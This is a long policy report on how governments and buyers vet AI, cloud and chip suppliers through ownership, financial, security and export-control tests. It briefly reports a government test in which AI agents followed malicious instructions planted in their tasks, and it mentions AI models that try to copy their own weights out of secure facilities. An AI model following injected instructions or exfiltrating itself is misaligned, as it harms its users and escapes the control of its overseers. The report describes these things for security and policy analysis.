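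Suppose two American funds own 20% and 18% of a French cloud company. The company passes because each fund owns less than 24% and together they own 38%. If a Canadian investor then buys 2%, the foreign total rises to 40% and the company fails, though its security has not changed.

American technology can still qualify if a European company controls the service. S3NS, controlled by the French defence group Thales, offers cloud services built on Google's technology and obtained the qualification in December 2025. This arrangement makes it harder for an American court to order the operator to hand over data. The service still depends on Google for software updates, which a future American government could restrict.

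The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider within American jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" when it receives a valid order, even if the data is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft France executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement, though he said this had not yet happened. Encryption helps when only the customer holds the key, but an ordinary AI service has to decrypt a question before a model can answer it.

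Critics reply that ownership limits raise costs without making a service harder to hack. A foreign company has to set up a separate service under local control, and its customers have fewer suppliers. US policy is in line with the critics on separate services. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* cites White House guidance that the programme should not require companies to build dedicated clouds for federal use. European ownership also doesn't prevent accidents. In 2021 a fire destroyed a Strasbourg data centre owned by the French company OVHcloud, and some customers lost their data.

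Both sides are right, but about different risks, since an ownership limit guards against lawful foreign orders while good password security guards against criminals stealing passwords. The limit therefore makes most sense for data that a foreign government would want, such as defence or police records, and much less for a town's library catalogue. France takes roughly this approach. A 2024 law requires its state bodies to protect particularly sensitive data in commercial clouds from access by non-EU authorities. EU countries argued for years about including a similar test in a Europe-wide cloud certificate, and a March 2024 draft left it out.

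The European Commission uses a more flexible method for its own purchases. Its Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 grades a service from 0 to 4 on each of eight objectives. A bid that falls below the buyer's minimum on any objective is rejected, and the rest receive a weighted score:

| Objective | Weight |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | 20% |
| Strategic control, including ownership | 15% |
| Operations | 15% |
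| Technology | 15% |
| Legal and jurisdictional exposure | 10% |
| Data and AI | 10% |
| Security and compliance | 10% |
| Environmental sustainability | 5% |

A supplier that earned half marks for legal exposure and full marks on everything else would still score 95 out of 100. The scoring weights alone would therefore rarely exclude a company that has to obey American orders. The buyer can exclude such a company by setting a high enough minimum grade.

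In January 2026 the Commission also proposed a revision of the EU's Cybersecurity Act that deals with high-risk suppliers. The Commission could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern, for example because its laws make companies report software flaws to the state, and then restrict suppliers that the country controls. Mobile networks would have to remove listed suppliers' equipment within 36 months. The restrictions could extend to other critical sectors, so they might eventually affect AI suppliers. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the proposal before it becomes law, and they may change it considerably.

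### Chinese preferences and American bans

China has gone further than Europe in favouring its own suppliers. In November 2025 Reuters, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that officials had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel their orders. Officials would decide case by case on projects that were further along. The policy would exclude an NVIDIA chip from a new state-funded data centre even if the chip passed every test for hidden functions.

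China also publishes lists of approved products. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, a state body, published its first "security and reliability" list in December 2023, covering processors, operating systems and databases. Its assessors consider the product's core technology and security, and whether the developer can keep making and supporting it. Approval lasts three years. The processors on the first list all came from Chinese companies, but not all of their designs were originally Chinese. Hygon, for example, developed its processors from technology licensed from AMD. In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Beijing had for the first time added AI chips, from companies including Huawei and Cambricon, to a separate procurement list.

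A milder preference applies to Chinese government purchasing more generally. Since January 2026, buyers have reduced the price of a domestic product by 20% when comparing it with a foreign one. A Chinese server priced at 100,000 yuan counts as 80,000, so it beats an equally good foreign server priced at 85,000. The rule defines a domestic product by where it is made, so products from a foreign company's factory in China can qualify.

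These policies give Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed market and protect buyers from American export controls, which could cut off their supply. But data centres may get slower chips or weaker software. A supplier can also be on one government's approved list and another's blacklist. Phytium, whose processors are on China's approved list, has been on the US Entity List since 2021.

American rules on Chinese AI are narrower, but they too depend on the supplier's identity. The US defence authorisation act for 2026 ordered the Defense Department to remove from its systems AI made by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, or its backer High-Flyer. It also barred contractors from using that AI in their work for the department, with waivers for purposes such as research. Several civilian agencies had already banned DeepSeek from their devices in early 2025. A bill introduced that June, the No Adversarial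 AI Act, would have created a government-wide list of AI from hostile countries, but the defence act did not create one.

One reason for such bans is that DeepSeek's app sends users' data to China. That reason does not apply when an American company runs a downloaded DeepSeek model on its own servers. The defence ban appears to cover this case anyway, because it depends on who developed the model rather than where it runs.

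In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested AI agents built on DeepSeek models. Agents using the most secure of these models were on average 12 times more likely than agents using leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. The US government has an interest in this result, but other laboratories can repeat this kind of test. DeepSeek could presumably fix the weakness in a later model but would remain banned.

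### What each test inspects

| Test | Product | Organisation | Home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP | Security of a cloud service | Security procedures | No general test |
| SecNumCloud 3.2 | Security of a cloud service | Procedures, shareholders and control | Must be in the EU |
| Commission framework | Technology and security | Ownership, operations and supply chain | Exposure to non-EU law |
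| Chinese security and reliability list | Core technology and security | Ability to keep supplying | First processor list entirely Chinese |
| US defence ban on DeepSeek | Not tested | Named developer and its backer | The main reason for the ban |

Product tests give foreign suppliers the best chance to show they can be trusted, but the tests are expensive and soon go out of date. Governments can ban suppliers by nationality at little cost, but they learn nothing about domestic suppliers by doing so.

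Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Justice Department systems, although the department required US citizens to do this work. Microsoft's written security plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers. The company says it told Justice officials about them before 2020, but a Justice employee says officials learned of the arrangement from ProPublica's reporting. A ban on Chinese suppliers would not have caught it, because Microsoft is American. An examiner would have had to ask who could log in to the system and where those people worked.

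## What do financial and ownership thresholds test, and whom do they exclude?

An examiner can check whether a supplier meets a minimum turnover or a limit on foreign shareholding using only its accounts and share register. This is much quicker than finding out who can log in to the supplier's systems, which also takes skill. Gatekeepers in the AI markets use four kinds of threshold, and each is evidence of something different.

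| Threshold | Evidence of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Turnover, net worth or a deposit | Ability to deliver | India's panel of subsidised computing suppliers |
| Capital, insurance or a default fund | Ability to pay for losses | Membership of a futures clearing house |
| Ownership share | Foreign or sanctioned control | The US rule on affiliates of listed companies |
| Investment in the gatekeeper's country | Political commitment | The Emirates' matching investment in the United States |

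A company can pass one of these tests and fail another. A rich cloud company may have a sanctioned owner, and an honest start-up may be unable to afford to replace its chips after a fire.

### India's search for 10,000 GPUs

The Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore, or about $1.2 billion (a crore is ten million). One aim was to give researchers, start-ups and public bodies cheap access to AI chips, which the tender called GPUs. On 16 August 2024 the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) invited companies to join a panel of approved suppliers that would rent out computing power (MeitY 2025). The government wanted access to at least 10,000 GPUs without buying them itself.

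The ministry originally required an average annual turnover of Rs 100 crore (about $12 million) from the lead bidder and Rs 50 crore from each other member of a consortium. Bidders also had to offer at least 1,000 AI computing units. Smaller companies complained at a meeting in September that the terms shut them out, according to Inc42's *IndiaAI Mission*. The ministry then halved both turnover requirements and relaxed the technical requirements for the chips.

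Even the original turnover figure was modest for the size of the job. The smallest permitted offer, 1,000 GPUs, would earn just over Rs 100 crore a year if the GPUs were never idle, at the average price of Rs 115 per GPU-hour that later emerged (1,000 × 8,760 hours × Rs 115). The ministry was therefore asking a lead bidder for past turnover about equal to one year's earnings from the smallest offer. European Union law normally lets a public buyer demand more, up to a yearly turnover of twice the value of the contract, and the Indian panel was to run for three years.

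A bank guarantee was probably the bigger obstacle. Bidders without a purchase order for their chips had to provide a guarantee of Rs 1 crore for every ten GPUs, which they would forfeit if they failed to produce the order within three months of joining the panel. For 1,000 GPUs, the guarantee is Rs 100 crore, twice the relaxed turnover requirement. Sumant Parimal of the advisory firm Innogress Ventures, quoted by SME Connect, thought only companies with a turnover of perhaps Rs 200 crore to Rs 500 crore could take that risk. He expected the lower turnover requirement to admit a few more bidders but not many start-ups.

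The guarantee is better evidence than turnover that a supplier will deliver. A company can earn Rs 50 crore by selling office laptops without being able to run a thousand AI chips, whereas a company that risks Rs 100 crore presumably believes it can get the chips. But Parimal also pointed out that a single vendor controlled most of the supply. A capable bidder could lose its money because that vendor served larger customers first, so the guarantee partly tests whether a company can afford that loss.

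The nineteen bidders ranged from Tata Communications, part of one of India's largest business groups, to much less familiar companies such as Vensysco Technologies. IndiaAI, the agency that runs the mission, had a committee judge eligibility and technical merit first, and opened the price bids only of companies that passed. In January 2025 the government announced ten successful companies, including Tata Communications and Vensysco. Another, the data centre company Yotta, had offered about half of all the GPUs.

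The suppliers then had to accept the lowest price that anyone bid, which Indian procurement officials call the L1 rate. In March 2025, the government told India's upper house that the panel had offered 14,517 GPUs at L1 rates, 45% more than its target (Rajya Sabha, 2025). The government would also pay up to 40% of an eligible user's bill, which would lower the average price from Rs 115 to Rs 69 an hour, or about 80 US cents.

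These prices are very good for users, but the L1 rate is also an unofficial size test, because a large company that borrows cheaply and buys chips in bulk can set a price that a small one cannot match, whatever the small company's turnover. The government held further rounds, and by late 2025 it counted more than 38,000 GPUs in the scheme. That total is good evidence that the thresholds did not leave the scheme short of GPUs, but it is weaker evidence of delivery, since it counts the GPUs that companies committed rather than the hours that researchers used.

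### How a futures exchange decides whom it can rely on

Futures exchanges check whether a member could cover its losses, because a member that cannot pay its debts can cost money to many people who never dealt with it, whereas a data centre operator that breaks its promises mostly hurts its own customers. These checks have become relevant to AI because exchanges now want to offer futures on the price of computing power.

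CME Group (2026), the largest American futures exchange company, planned to launch two such contracts on 5 October. Each represents a month's rent of one NVIDIA chip, either an H100 or a B200, and follows an index of hourly prices from the data company Silicon Data. An AI developer can buy contracts now, and if rental prices rise, its gains will offset its higher bills.

Suppose a data centre company worries about falling prices instead and sells 10,000 H100 contracts at $2 an hour. A month has about 730 hours, so the contracts are worth $14.6 million. If the price rises to $2.50, the company owes $3.65 million. To check that the company can pay, the exchange collects a deposit, called margin, when the company makes the trade, and collects losses every day as the price moves.

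Most traders deal with the exchange's clearing house through a clearing member, usually a bank or broker, which promises to pay if the trader doesn't. The clearing house therefore examines its members much more closely than it examines the traders behind them. An applicant normally has to show that it has enough capital for the positions it will guarantee, that its staff and systems can meet margin calls at short notice, and that it monitors its own customers. Members also pay into a default fund. If a member fails, the clearing house uses that member's margin and default fund contribution first, then usually some of its own money, and then the other members' contributions.

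When a clearing member defaults, the other members sometimes have to pay for the losses. In September 2018 the Norwegian electricity trader Einar Aas, who belonged to Nasdaq's European clearing house as an individual, could not cover his losses on a bet about Nordic and German power prices. His margin was too small, and the default took about €107 million from the other members' contributions and €7 million from Nasdaq. A high capital requirement would have kept him out. Requiring more margin for such a concentrated bet would also have protected the other members, without excluding anyone for being small.

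Regulators have had to stop clearing houses from setting capital requirements too high. A clearing house's existing members are often the large banks that new members would compete with. In the years after the 2008 financial crisis, the London clearing house LCH required members of its interest-rate swap service to have $5 billion in capital. In 2011 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, barred clearing houses from requiring more than $50 million in capital from a company that wants to clear swaps. Clearing houses may still limit a member's positions according to its capital, so a small member can join but cannot take on more risk than its capital can cover.

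CME's contracts on AI computing come under the rules of NYMEX, its energy and metals exchange, so members face the same rules that already apply to oil futures. Those rules were designed to test financial resources. The rival exchange company ICE plans contracts that settle in cash, according to Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5*, so nobody has to provide computing power. A hedge fund that owns no chips could sell a contract on 10,000 of them. Membership of such an exchange is therefore not evidence that a company runs a reliable data centre or knows who its tenants are. A marketplace that sold actual computing hours would also have to test whether suppliers can deliver them, as India did.

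On 19 August 2026, the CFTC asked the public what an exchange should consider before listing compute derivatives, and it took comments until 20 October, according to Baker Botts' *CFTC Seeks Comment on Listing of Compute Derivatives*. *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reported that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, objected to the long review because the prediction market Kalshi already offered a similar product. CME missed its October launch date. At the end of that month, the exchanges were still preparing to launch and the CFTC had received more than 100 responses, according to *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026).

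### How a listed owner can stay below 50%

Ownership thresholds test who controls a company rather than its finances. The Entity List has traditionally applied only to the companies it names, so a legally separate subsidiary with a different name was free of its parent's restrictions. For example, BIS put the Chinese server maker Inspur Group on the list in March 2023 but did not add six of its subsidiaries until March 2025. For those two years, an exporter searching the list for the subsidiaries' names would not have found them.

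BIS tried to close this gap on 30 September 2025 with its Affiliates Rule. The rule extends the restrictions to any foreign company owned 50% or more by companies on the Entity List or the separate list of military end users, or by people and companies under some of the Treasury's sanctions programmes.

BIS adds together the stakes that companies on the Entity List hold in a buyer, and automatically restricts the buyer if the total is at least 50%. In an example that National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* uses, two listed companies own 30% and 20% of a Singaporean company that wants to buy AI servers. The total is exactly 50%, so the buyer needs the same licences as its owners, although it would pass if BIS looked at each owner separately. If the smaller owner then sells 1% of the buyer to an employee, the total falls to 49% and the automatic restriction disappears, even if the two owners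 still choose the whole board.

The table compares three ways of testing the same company.

| Owners | Largest listed stake | All listed stakes added (BIS) | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| One listed company has 60% and runs it | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Two listed companies have 30% and 20% and choose the board | Passes | Caught | Caught |
| Two listed companies have 30% and 19% and choose the board | Passes | Passes | Caught |
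| Two listed companies have 25% each, but the founder has 50% and sole control | Passes | Caught | Passes |

A control test gives the most sensible result in every row but is the hardest to apply. The exporter would have to read shareholder agreements and find out who appoints the directors, who lends the company money and whether two investors have agreed to vote together. Counting shares needs less judgement, but in the third row it leaves the exporter with no automatic duty to get a licence even though listed companies run the business.

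The rule gives odder results when ownership runs through a chain of companies. BIS applies the 50% test separately at each level instead of multiplying the percentages, as Kharon, which sells ownership and sanctions data, explains. Once restricted owners together hold at least 50% of a company, that company counts as a restricted owner of the companies below it. Suppose a listed company owns 50% of a holding company, which owns 50% of a distributor, which owns 50% of a data centre. The rule covers the data centre, although the listed company's share of its profits is only 12.5% (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If the listed company instead owned 49% of the holding company, and the holding company owned all of the distributor and the data centre, the listed company's share of the profits would be 49%, but the rule would cover none of the three companies.

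There is some logic to this, although it looks perverse. Someone who owns half of each company in a chain can usually block or steer decisions all the way down, so their control shrinks more slowly than their share of the profit. The weakness is the cutoff at the top of the chain, where one percentage point of ownership decides the status of every company below.

BIS partly makes up for this by treating "significant minority ownership" by a listed company, or shared leadership with one, as a red flag that calls for more investigation. An exporter that knows a listed company has some stake in the buyer must find out how large the stake is. If it cannot, it must apply for a licence before shipping. A buyer therefore cannot avoid the rule just by refusing to show its share register, as long as the exporter knows enough to ask for it.

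Other gaps are deliberate. The rule does not cover companies in the United States, whoever owns them, and a listed subsidiary does not bring restrictions on its unlisted parent. Sharing an address with a listed company does not by itself trigger restrictions, although BIS expects exporters to treat it as suspicious.

None of this arithmetic currently applies, because BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 as part of a trade truce with China. On 9 November 2026, it extended the suspension through 10 January 2027 to match an extension of the truce. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), a law firm's note, stresses that BIS has neither withdrawn nor revised the rule, so it will return unless BIS acts again. For now an exporter may deal with a listed company's unlisted subsidiary, but would probably break the law if the subsidiary were acting as a front for its parent.

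The suspension weakens the argument that the threshold is a neutral security test. A company whose owners have not changed can be an acceptable customer in September, restricted in October and acceptable again in November, depending on tariff talks. The suspension also makes it hard for a small exporter to decide whether to pay for ownership searches it may never need.

Sellers of advanced AI chips get less relief from the suspension of the Affiliates Rule than other exporters, because the 12 million TPP ceiling in the November 2026 rule depends on headquarters and applies whether or not the Affiliates Rule is in force. But a headquarters test can miss companies that would be covered if owners' shares were added together. If four unrelated Chinese investors each own 20% of a Singaporean company and a local manager owns the rest, the company is 80% Chinese-owned but may have no parent company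 in China.

### Investment in America as a condition of buying chips

In early 2026, the US Commerce Department considered a different kind of threshold that would have required the largest buyers of AI chips to invest in the United States. According to a draft that Alper and Nellis described for Reuters on 5 March, the rule would have applied almost everywhere, including in close American allies, with stricter conditions for larger installations.

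An installation of fewer than 1,000 chips could avoid a licence if the seller monitored it and the buyer agreed to software that stopped the chips from joining a larger cluster. A foreign company that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need its government to give assurances to the US government. For up to 200,000, American export control officials might also visit. For 200,000 or more, the department was considering requiring either investment in American AI data centres or security guarantees.

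Tom's Hardware's *US Commerce Department confirms harsh new AI export rules* gave a slightly different account, in which the chips were NVIDIA GB300s or their equivalent. Shipments of up to 1,000 would get faster approval, and larger ones would need the department's permission before applying for a licence. The top tier would apply when a single entity operated 200,000 or more in one country, and it would require both investment and talks between governments. The accounts agree on the sizes, but Reuters joined the top tier's requirements with "or" rather than "and", so under its version a trusted ally might have offered security guarantees without investing.

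The phrase "a single entity" would have raised the problem of split ownership again. Two sister companies with 150,000 chips each would both have fallen below the top tier unless officials counted them together. To do that, officials would have had to decide how much common ownership was enough.

The model was the American agreement with the United Arab Emirates of May 2025. That October the United States approved several billion dollars' worth of NVIDIA exports after the Emirates made concrete plans to invest a similar amount in the United States, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025), which relied on unnamed officials and others familiar with the matter. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* later announced that G42 and the Saudi company Humain could each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. BIS again tied the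 arrangement to matching investment when it wrote the Emirates' approved list into its regulations in July 2026, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. G42's 35,000 chips would have been far too few to reach the investment tier in the March draft, but the Emirates' money bought a standing arrangement, which was worth more than one shipment.

The licences for the Emirates required a dollar of investment in American AI infrastructure for every dollar the country spent on building its own. Tom's Hardware overstated the cost of this condition when it concluded that the same terms would make the hardware twice as expensive for other countries, because the investor would own a share of the American data centre it funded. Suppose a company spends $10 billion at home and must invest another $10 billion in the United States. If the American investment earns 6% a year and the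 company could have earned 8% elsewhere, the condition costs it $200 million a year, or 2% of what it spent at home.

But the condition doubles the money the buyer must raise at the start. An oil state with a large investment fund can do this fairly easily, and may have wanted to buy American assets anyway, but a data centre company in Poland or Kenya probably can't raise that much. The threshold therefore selects buyers by the wealth of their backers rather than by their country's record on smuggling.

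The investment condition, like the 51% American-content test for export consortia, is weak evidence of security. The best argument for it is that a country with billions of dollars in American data centres has something to lose if its chips turn up in China, because the US government could freeze those assets or penalise their owners. But this threat deters only the owners, and the person who diverts the chips may be a warehouse manager or a tenant of the data centre. The threat also works only if the US government would punish a partner that is a major investor, and the investment gives it a reason not to.

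Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, made a similar distinction when the draft leaked. He thought the rule could help the government address diversion to China, but that its global scope raised the concern that officials wanted leverage in negotiations with allies. The Commerce Department confirmed it was discussing how to formalise the approach of its Middle Eastern agreements, but denied it was returning to the AI Diffusion Rule, which it called "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous".

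A government website showed the draft under review from 26 February, and the department withdrew it on 13 March. An official said that all the discussions had been preliminary, while a former official told Freifeld, also of Reuters, that the administration was probably divided over how to combine AI dominance with national security. The chip rule that BIS issued in November has no investment tier, but it leaves many licences to case-by-case review, where officials can still raise investment without publishing a figure.

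### Do thresholds protect buyers or incumbents?

Small companies can reasonably object to most of these tests. Turnover requirements favor established companies, because a new supplier cannot reach the required turnover without the contracts it is trying to win. Existing suppliers may also help write the rules, as the banks did at clearing houses. Investment conditions similarly favor American cloud companies that are already building at home, which would have much less trouble meeting them than foreign competitors would. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* argues that such terms also give buyers a reason to look for alternatives to American chips.

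India's experience partly supports this complaint. Companies said the turnover requirement kept them out, and the ministry agreed and relaxed it. The ministry was then offered more GPUs than it had asked for. But it is impossible to tell how much the relaxation contributed, because Yotta offered many of them and was not a small company in need of help. The minimum of 1,000 chips and the guarantee remained serious obstacles for a start-up with 100 good chips and a few reliable customers.

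The usual defence of financial thresholds is that thinly financed suppliers fail and harm their customers. In September 2013 the American cloud storage company Nirvanix gave its customers about two weeks to retrieve their data before it shut down. Earlier that year the British IT company 2e2 collapsed, and its administrators asked customers for nearly £1 million to keep its data centres running while those customers moved elsewhere. An AI developer whose supplier failed during a long training run would be in a similar position, although it could take its saved weights elsewhere if it had kept copies.

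These failures justify testing a supplier's finances, but not relying on turnover to do it. Carillion, a British construction and services company with many government contracts, had a turnover of more than £5 billion in 2016. It collapsed in January 2018 with £29 million in cash and billions of pounds of debt. Its size made the failure worse because so many hospitals, schools and prisons depended on it. A buyer learns more from a supplier's cash, debts and repayment dates than from its turnover. This is especially true of data centre operators, which often borrow heavily to buy chips that lose value quickly.

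Supporters of thresholds also suspect that a poor supplier will sell to anyone, and an operator with idle chips and a loan payment due does have a strong motive to accept a customer that pays promptly and dislikes questions. But wealth has not been a reliable sign of good vetting. TSMC, one of the richest companies in the world, made the chips that ended up in Huawei's processors. The National Law Review mentions recent allegations of diversion to China involving Megaspeed, a Singaporean partner of NVIDIA, and a turnover test would do little to stop an established partner. Illegal sales also count toward turnover, so a successful smuggler would pass the threshold more easily than an honest competitor that turned the same customers away.

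Gatekeepers can protect themselves and exclude fewer small companies by matching the financial requirement to the amount at risk, as clearing houses do every day with margin. India could have let a company join with 100 GPUs and a guarantee of Rs 10 crore, then allowed it to offer more after six months of reliable service. Its consortium rule partly lowered the barrier. After the relaxation, junior members needed a turnover of only Rs 25 crore, but they still had to find a larger company willing to lead the bid. Admitting suppliers in small steps would give officials more companies to supervise, and users would sometimes have to split a job among several suppliers. A high minimum capacity is reasonable for large training runs, which need thousands of chips with fast links in one place, but much less so for a university laboratory that wants eight GPUs for a month.

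## Can suppliers of model weights be vetted?

The purpose of vetting depends on whether a supplier shares its model weights. When a company keeps its weights closed and runs the model only on its own servers, governments want to know whether it can protect them from theft. People who run a supplier's weights themselves want to know whether the model might do something harmful that the supplier has not mentioned. An examiner can judge protection against theft by checking locks, networks and staff. Hidden behaviour is harder to judge because nobody can reliably tell what a model will do by inspecting its weights.

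### The short life of the US control on closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the US control list as entry 4E091. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls*, a legal summary, the rule's controls on model weights would have been the first of their kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that much of a model's value lies in its weights, because developers often publish the basic design or competitors can work it out. Someone who steals the weights avoids the expense of training the model.

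The control applied to models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations. An H100 can do just under 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 30,000 H100s would reach the threshold in a little over three months. The 757 H100s that an operator may now set aside for restricted-country companies would need more than ten years.

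According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control exempted open-weight models of any size and closed models less powerful than the best open ones. BIS would have gained little by restricting a closed model when anyone could download a better open one.

Training compute is only a rough guide to a model's ability, though. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments), with 37 billion parameters active for each token. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. An American company that trained a closed model as efficiently could have built a very capable product without falling under the control.

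Companies could send controlled weights without a licence to a recipient whose headquarters, or whose parent's headquarters, was in one of the closest US allies. But the exporter first had to make sure that the storage facility met three sets of security conditions, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a law firm's guide. The Bureau of Industry and Security took them from its requirements for validated end users:

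- The facility needed security at the level of FedRAMP High, with an independent assessor to confirm it every year. Its server rooms could have no windows, and it needed either a constant guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.
- The weights had to sit on machines that no other organisation used, and the operator had to limit how fast data could leave them.
- The operator had to vet its staff and refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, army or intelligence service of a restricted country.

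The limit on outgoing data was the condition most specific to AI. The operator had to determine how much data each connection to the weights legitimately needed to send, and cap it at that amount. If someone could still extract the weights within six months at the capped rate, users could reach the model only through a narrow interface that the operator had secured against extraction. Extracting a one-terabyte model in six months requires about 63 kilobytes per second, or very roughly 16,000 tokens per second. A popular chatbot produces more text than that, so its operator would have needed the narrow interface.

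BIS added that none of this would "prevent intentional publication" of weights. The rule therefore protected only weights that a company wanted to keep secret. One developer could have broken it by keeping its weights in a server room with a window, while another lawfully published equally powerful weights on a public website.

The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced 4E091 and removed it with the rest of the Diffusion Rule in November 2026. It also removed a related rule for weights that foreign developers trained on chips made with American technology, as Holland & Knight explains.

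No US export rule now sets a security standard for storing closed weights, but some restrictions still affect who receives them. A company that rents a foreign data centre and provides models to customers from restricted countries can make that data centre subject to the 12 million TPP ceiling. Sending unpublished weights to a company on the Entity List would probably still need a licence, because the list's restrictions usually cover nearly all American software and technology.

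Outside export law, California has since January 2026 required large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, and it uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Neither law requires developers to pass an inspection before holding weights.

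### Five levels of protection against theft

The best-known leaks of model weights took little sophistication. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers, approving applicants case by case, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. In January 2024 an employee of an early customer of the French company Mistral leaked a version of an unreleased model. Both developers had chosen their recipients, but approving an organisation does little to stop someone inside it from copying the weights.

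*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, proposed five security levels (SLs) for grading a company's protection of its weights. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that the company's defences would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
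| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

An assessor who uses this scale has to judge whether the defences would work. That makes a level more informative than a checklist of measures, but two assessors could easily disagree about the same company. There is also no official certificate, so customers usually have to take a developer's word that it is "at SL3".

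The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to turn the top level into a standard. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft, with contributions from security staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. The group wants developers to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

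Under the draft, the weights would stay in a "weight enclave" inside a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Hardware would limit how fast data could leave the enclave, so that even an undetected thief could not remove the weights quickly enough to be useful. BIS's 2025 conditions relied on a similar idea but did not require a physical limit. The draft would require larger transfers to travel on encrypted drives, which could be very inconvenient, and it concedes that developers might find it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

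The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips, and leaves many ordinary security measures to later versions, so it can't yet serve as an admission test. It also postpones measures aimed specifically at AI models that try to copy themselves out, although it counts such models as a threat.

Even perfect protection of the weights would not fully prevent competitors from copying a model's abilities. They can train their own models on answers from the ordinary service, a technique called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to do this. Physical security around the servers would not have helped, but better checks on customers might have stopped some of those accounts.

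### How SL5 vets a developer's own suppliers

A developer that adopts SL5 also has to vet its own suppliers, because a sabotaged chip or network device could defeat its other defences. Thiergart and colleagues propose that it keep an inventory of its direct suppliers, recording what each one provides, which systems use it and how critical those systems are. The developer would then continuously assess suppliers against the same criteria, such as foreign ownership and how well a supplier checks its own suppliers.

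Contracts would pass the security requirements down to subcontractors. Where the market allows, the developer would also buy critical parts from more than one company. The draft requires more than one supplier for network links between sites, where all traffic would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers so that a flaw in one does not expose the data.

When AI chips arrive, the developer tests a sample before accepting them. It checks that a chip can stop the host computer from reading the chip's memory, can prove cryptographically what it is and what it is running, and rejects software without a valid signature. The American laboratories that test H200s bound for China measure speed, so a chip that passes their test could still fail the developer's. Inspectors would also X-ray critical hardware and test it electrically. They could still miss a hardware Trojan that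 activates only on a particular signal, so the draft also calls for chip companies to guard against tampering during design and manufacture.

Developers can't get all this from NVIDIA quickly, because a chip designer has to include security features before production starts. The draft found gaps in the security of chips available in early 2026. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips relied on the host's processor for part of their protection, and manufacturers' security models generally excluded physical attacks. An assessment also puts less pressure on a supplier that knows the customer can't buy elsewhere.

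Governments control some of the best vetting tools. The draft suggests using the Defense Department's trusted chip suppliers for some components, but private companies cannot use that programme unless they work for the government. Developers can ask job applicants to complete a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances, but they lack the government's sources for checking the answers. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5.

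### Whose models can join an American export package?

The American AI Exports Program has a stricter ownership test for models than for data, security or applications. The International Trade Administration's call for proposals sets two conditions for the owner of a model's intellectual property. No country of concern, or company or citizen of one, may own or control that owner through "a voting or ownership interest", and American people or companies must own and control at least 51% of it.

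In the other layers, only a majority stake from a country of concern disqualifies a supplier. The wording for models sets no minimum, so read literally, it would exclude an American developer if a Chinese citizen owned a few of its shares. Publicly traded developers could rarely rule out such shareholders. Officials presumably ignore small public shareholdings, but the call does not specify a cutoff.

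Open-weight models can meet the 51% American-ownership condition more easily, because a qualifying American company can satisfy it by deploying, integrating, fine-tuning, securing and supporting the model. A French developer's closed model would need a National Champion exception, which covers only France. If the developer published the weights and an American company supported them, the consortium would apparently need no exception and could offer the same model in Germany.

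The Commerce Department will not designate a package containing an open-weight model if the model's developer is incorporated or mainly based in a country of concern, or has a majority owner from one. An American company therefore cannot include a Chinese open-weight model in a designated package.

| Product | Supplier or owner | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Security software | 49% Chinese-owned | Passes |
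| Closed model | 95% American-owned, 5% Chinese-owned | Fails on a literal reading |
| Closed model | French-owned | Fails without an exception |
| Open-weight model | French-owned, with American support | Passes |
| Open-weight model | Chinese developer, with American support | Fails |

The call does not define "developed", although developers often build on one another's weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer political questions the original avoided. DeepSeek had done most of the training, so the ban probably covers R1 1776, but a consortium could argue that Perplexity developed the new version. Officials would have to decide how much retraining makes a new model.

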